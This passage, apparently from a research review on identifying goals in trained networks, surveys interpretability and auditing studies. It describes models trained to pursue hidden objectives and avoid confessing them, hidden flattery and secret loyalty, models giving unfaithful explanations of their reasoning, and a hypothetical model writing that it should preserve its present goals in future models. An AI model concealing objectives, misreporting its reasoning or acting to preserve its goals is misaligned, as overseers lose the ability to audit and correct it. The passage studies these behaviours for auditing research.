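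This account led to two successful predictions. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, and its paths faded over longer distances. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, it solved a 40 × 40 level. They also noticed that the channels don't record a path's length, although each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The network takes whichever path connects first, usually the shorter one, and they used this to make it take the longer of two paths. Few other descriptions of a network's algorithm have had such direct tests on new inputs and changed weights.

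Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal search. There is strong evidence that it represents plans and that these plans determine its moves. Bush and colleagues also show examples in which the plan adapts when walls appear or disappear. A selection claim requires this kind of adaptation, but these are individual cases rather than a measured rate.

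The evidence about the goal of the plans is weaker. In Sokoban, the marked squares are always the ones that earn the reward, so these experiments can't separate two possible goals the way moving the coin did. The goal also seems to lie in the weights that start paths at the marked squares, and there is no obvious goal variable to copy from one run to another.

Both studies tested their claims by intervention, but neither compared the network with a complete causal model, which causal abstraction requires. The later study's account is closer to a circuit with labeled parts, supported by a detailed reading of the weights.

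### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, sometimes selects a rhyme before it reaches the end of a line of verse. The model writes one token at a time, so it could in principle wait until then. The researchers built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept, and traced how the features influenced one another. They then tested the resulting hypotheses by changing activations in the original model.

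In one example, the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", and the model completed the second as "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature there made the second line more likely to end in "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. Replacing both features with one for "green" affected the second line only when done at the line break.

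In a random sample of 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. This resembles an interchange intervention on a very small algorithm that stores a word at the line break and then writes a line ending with it. The experiment supports a representational claim, that the stored state represents a future word, and a narrow selection claim, that this state helps select the words before it. The experiment used circuit discovery followed by interventions.

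Choosing a word in advance is much weaker than having a goal, because the choice lasts for one line and concerns only the model's own text. MacDermott and colleagues warned that it is easy to make any system look goal-directed towards its own actions. The injected words also show that the state doesn't have to serve the rhyme. After a first line ending in "light", the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which completes the injected plan but doesn't rhyme. If a lasting goal of rhyming had controlled the choice, one might expect the model to correct it, although the intervention may have been too strong for that.

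It is also unclear how common this planning is. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined, and they don't know whether the model had no plan in the others or their tools missed it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui looked for planning in three families of open models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, at more than ten sizes. Probes could decode the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, and did better in larger models. But when Ma and Rui swapped activations between runs, they found that only the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model relied on this information.

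### A goal that researchers put there

Researchers can check a claim about a model's goal more easily if they trained the goal into the model themselves. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). As Lindsey and colleagues describe it, the training data included an invented study that listed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training rewarded the model for acting on some of the biases and penalised it for mentioning them.

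The model also began to act on listed biases it had never been rewarded for, and on new ones that appeared only in its prompt. This is good behavioural evidence for a general goal of pleasing reward models. The response to new biases also gives some support to a selection claim, since the model's behaviour changed with what it read about how to please reward models.

Lindsey and colleagues looked for this goal inside the model. They found a feature for the biases in the invented study and tested it on 100 short questions and statements. The feature was active on all 100 when they were formatted as a conversation with an assistant, but on only one when they were not. Several related features showed a similar pattern. Training had apparently tied the idea of these biases to the assistant character, whatever the conversation was about.

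Suppressing the features weakened the behaviour. One untrained bias was to follow a poem with an extra verse about the poem itself, and the probability of starting such a verse fell from about 48% to 12%. After a list of law schools, the share of samples in which the model advised the user to report crimes to the emergency services fell from 42% to 6%, and the share in which it advised the user to vote fell from 56% to 0%.

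By contrast, when the model answered "Chocolate" to a question about the best ingredient for a soup, most of the influence came from a direct association between recipes and chocolate and bypassed the features for biases. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables". So the model has both a general tendency to please reward models and a separate habit that training instilled directly, and both can contribute to the same answer.

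The evidence is better for this model than for most others, because its behaviour on new biases and the effects of suppression support the same conclusion. But suppression is a test of a circuit, so it shows that the behaviour depends on the features and reveals less about what they represent than swapping in a different goal would. The researchers also knew what they were looking for. Lindsey and colleagues caution that finding nothing wrong with a model using their method would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe.

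### Audits without the answer

Auditors normally don't know in advance which hidden behaviour they are looking for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to test how well auditors do in this situation. They trained 14 hidden behaviours into a large open model, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. For each behaviour, they combined two ways of instilling it with two ways of teaching the model not to confess.

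The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. Besides ordinary chat, the auditor could use one extra tool at a time. The table lists some of these tools.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues plain text, from many generated prompts | 58.0% |
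| Model writes the user's next message, from many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Auditor fixes the start of the answer, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Activations shifted towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. Marks and co-workers had introduced one of them, in which the model writes the user's message, because a model that has learned to withhold information as the assistant may still output it in another role.

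Tools that use activations helped less. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any kind of model.

These results measure the tool and the auditor together, so they don't show that internal evidence is useless. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the auditor ignored or misread good evidence from some tools, so a more capable auditor might make better use of them. The results do show that, in early 2026, asking many varied questions was the better way to find a hidden behaviour. A correct guess also supports only a claim about the network's behaviour.

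Arghal and colleagues combined behavioural tests with probes to study a language model in a grid world. The model coped well when they transformed the grid without making it harder, but irrelevant cues that resembled a goal affected its moves. An auditor who saw only those moves could have attributed the wrong goal to the model.

### Goals in written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives researchers another kind of evidence. For example, a model in training might write, unprompted, that its actions will affect future models and that it should act to preserve its present goals in them.

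A researcher who infers a goal from this passage relies on the model's text, not on a circuit, a causal abstraction or the shape of the loss. That text is an output, so by itself it supports only a behavioural claim. It would support a stronger claim if it accurately described the process that selected the model's actions, but such text isn't always accurate.

In a simple example from Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59, and explained that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But inside the model, one path had estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. In a second example, a user suggested an answer to a calculation involving cos(23423), which the model couldn't compute. The model wrote down steps that led to the suggested answer, but it had worked backwards from that answer to find an intermediate value that fitted.

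Even accurate text can be hard to interpret. OpenAI researchers found that after extensive reinforcement learning, some models wrote such elaborate reasoning about tests and rewards that it was hard to tell whether they thought they were in an alignment evaluation. A model might also recognise the evaluation but wrongly conclude that obeying every instruction, even a dangerous one, would earn the reward. Its actions would then reflect that mistake as much as its goal.

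Written reasoning has one advantage over a later explanation because it is part of the model's input when the model produces its next actions. Researchers could delete or rewrite the passage about future models and see whether the later actions change. If the actions changed, that would show that the text helps determine them, but the test would miss any reasoning the model hadn't written down.

### Has anyone found a goal from loss geometry?

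No study seems to have established a trained network's goal from loss geometry or linear-logic semantics. The closest work is *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, in which Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extend singular learning theory to reinforcement learning. They replace the loss with regret, the gap between the best possible average reward and a policy's average reward. They prove that λ again determines how strongly a form of Bayesian inference favours a solution, and predict that training moves from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret.

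They tested this on a simulated mouse that had to find cheese in a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and could be anywhere in the others. Training went through three stages:

1. The mouse moved up or left with equal probability.
2. It headed for the top-left region and passed through the cheese on the way if it could.
3. It went straight to the cheese, wherever it was.

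At each change of stage, regret fell sharply and the estimate of λ rose.

The second stage resembles the CoinRun network's tendency to go right, and the theory may explain why such tendencies can last. In the grid, the mouse lost some reward by heading for the corner, so more training eventually favoured the more complex policy. In CoinRun, going right lost the network no reward during training. If going right also has a lower λ than seeking the coin, Bayesian inference would favour it however long the training lasted. Testing this inference from the theory would require estimating λ for CoinRun networks that go right and for ones that seek the coin.

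In the grid experiment, the claim about the mouse's goal is behavioural because the evidence for it came from the mouse's movements. The rise in λ showed that a more complex policy had replaced a simpler one, but it would not have shown that the new policy's goal was cheese.
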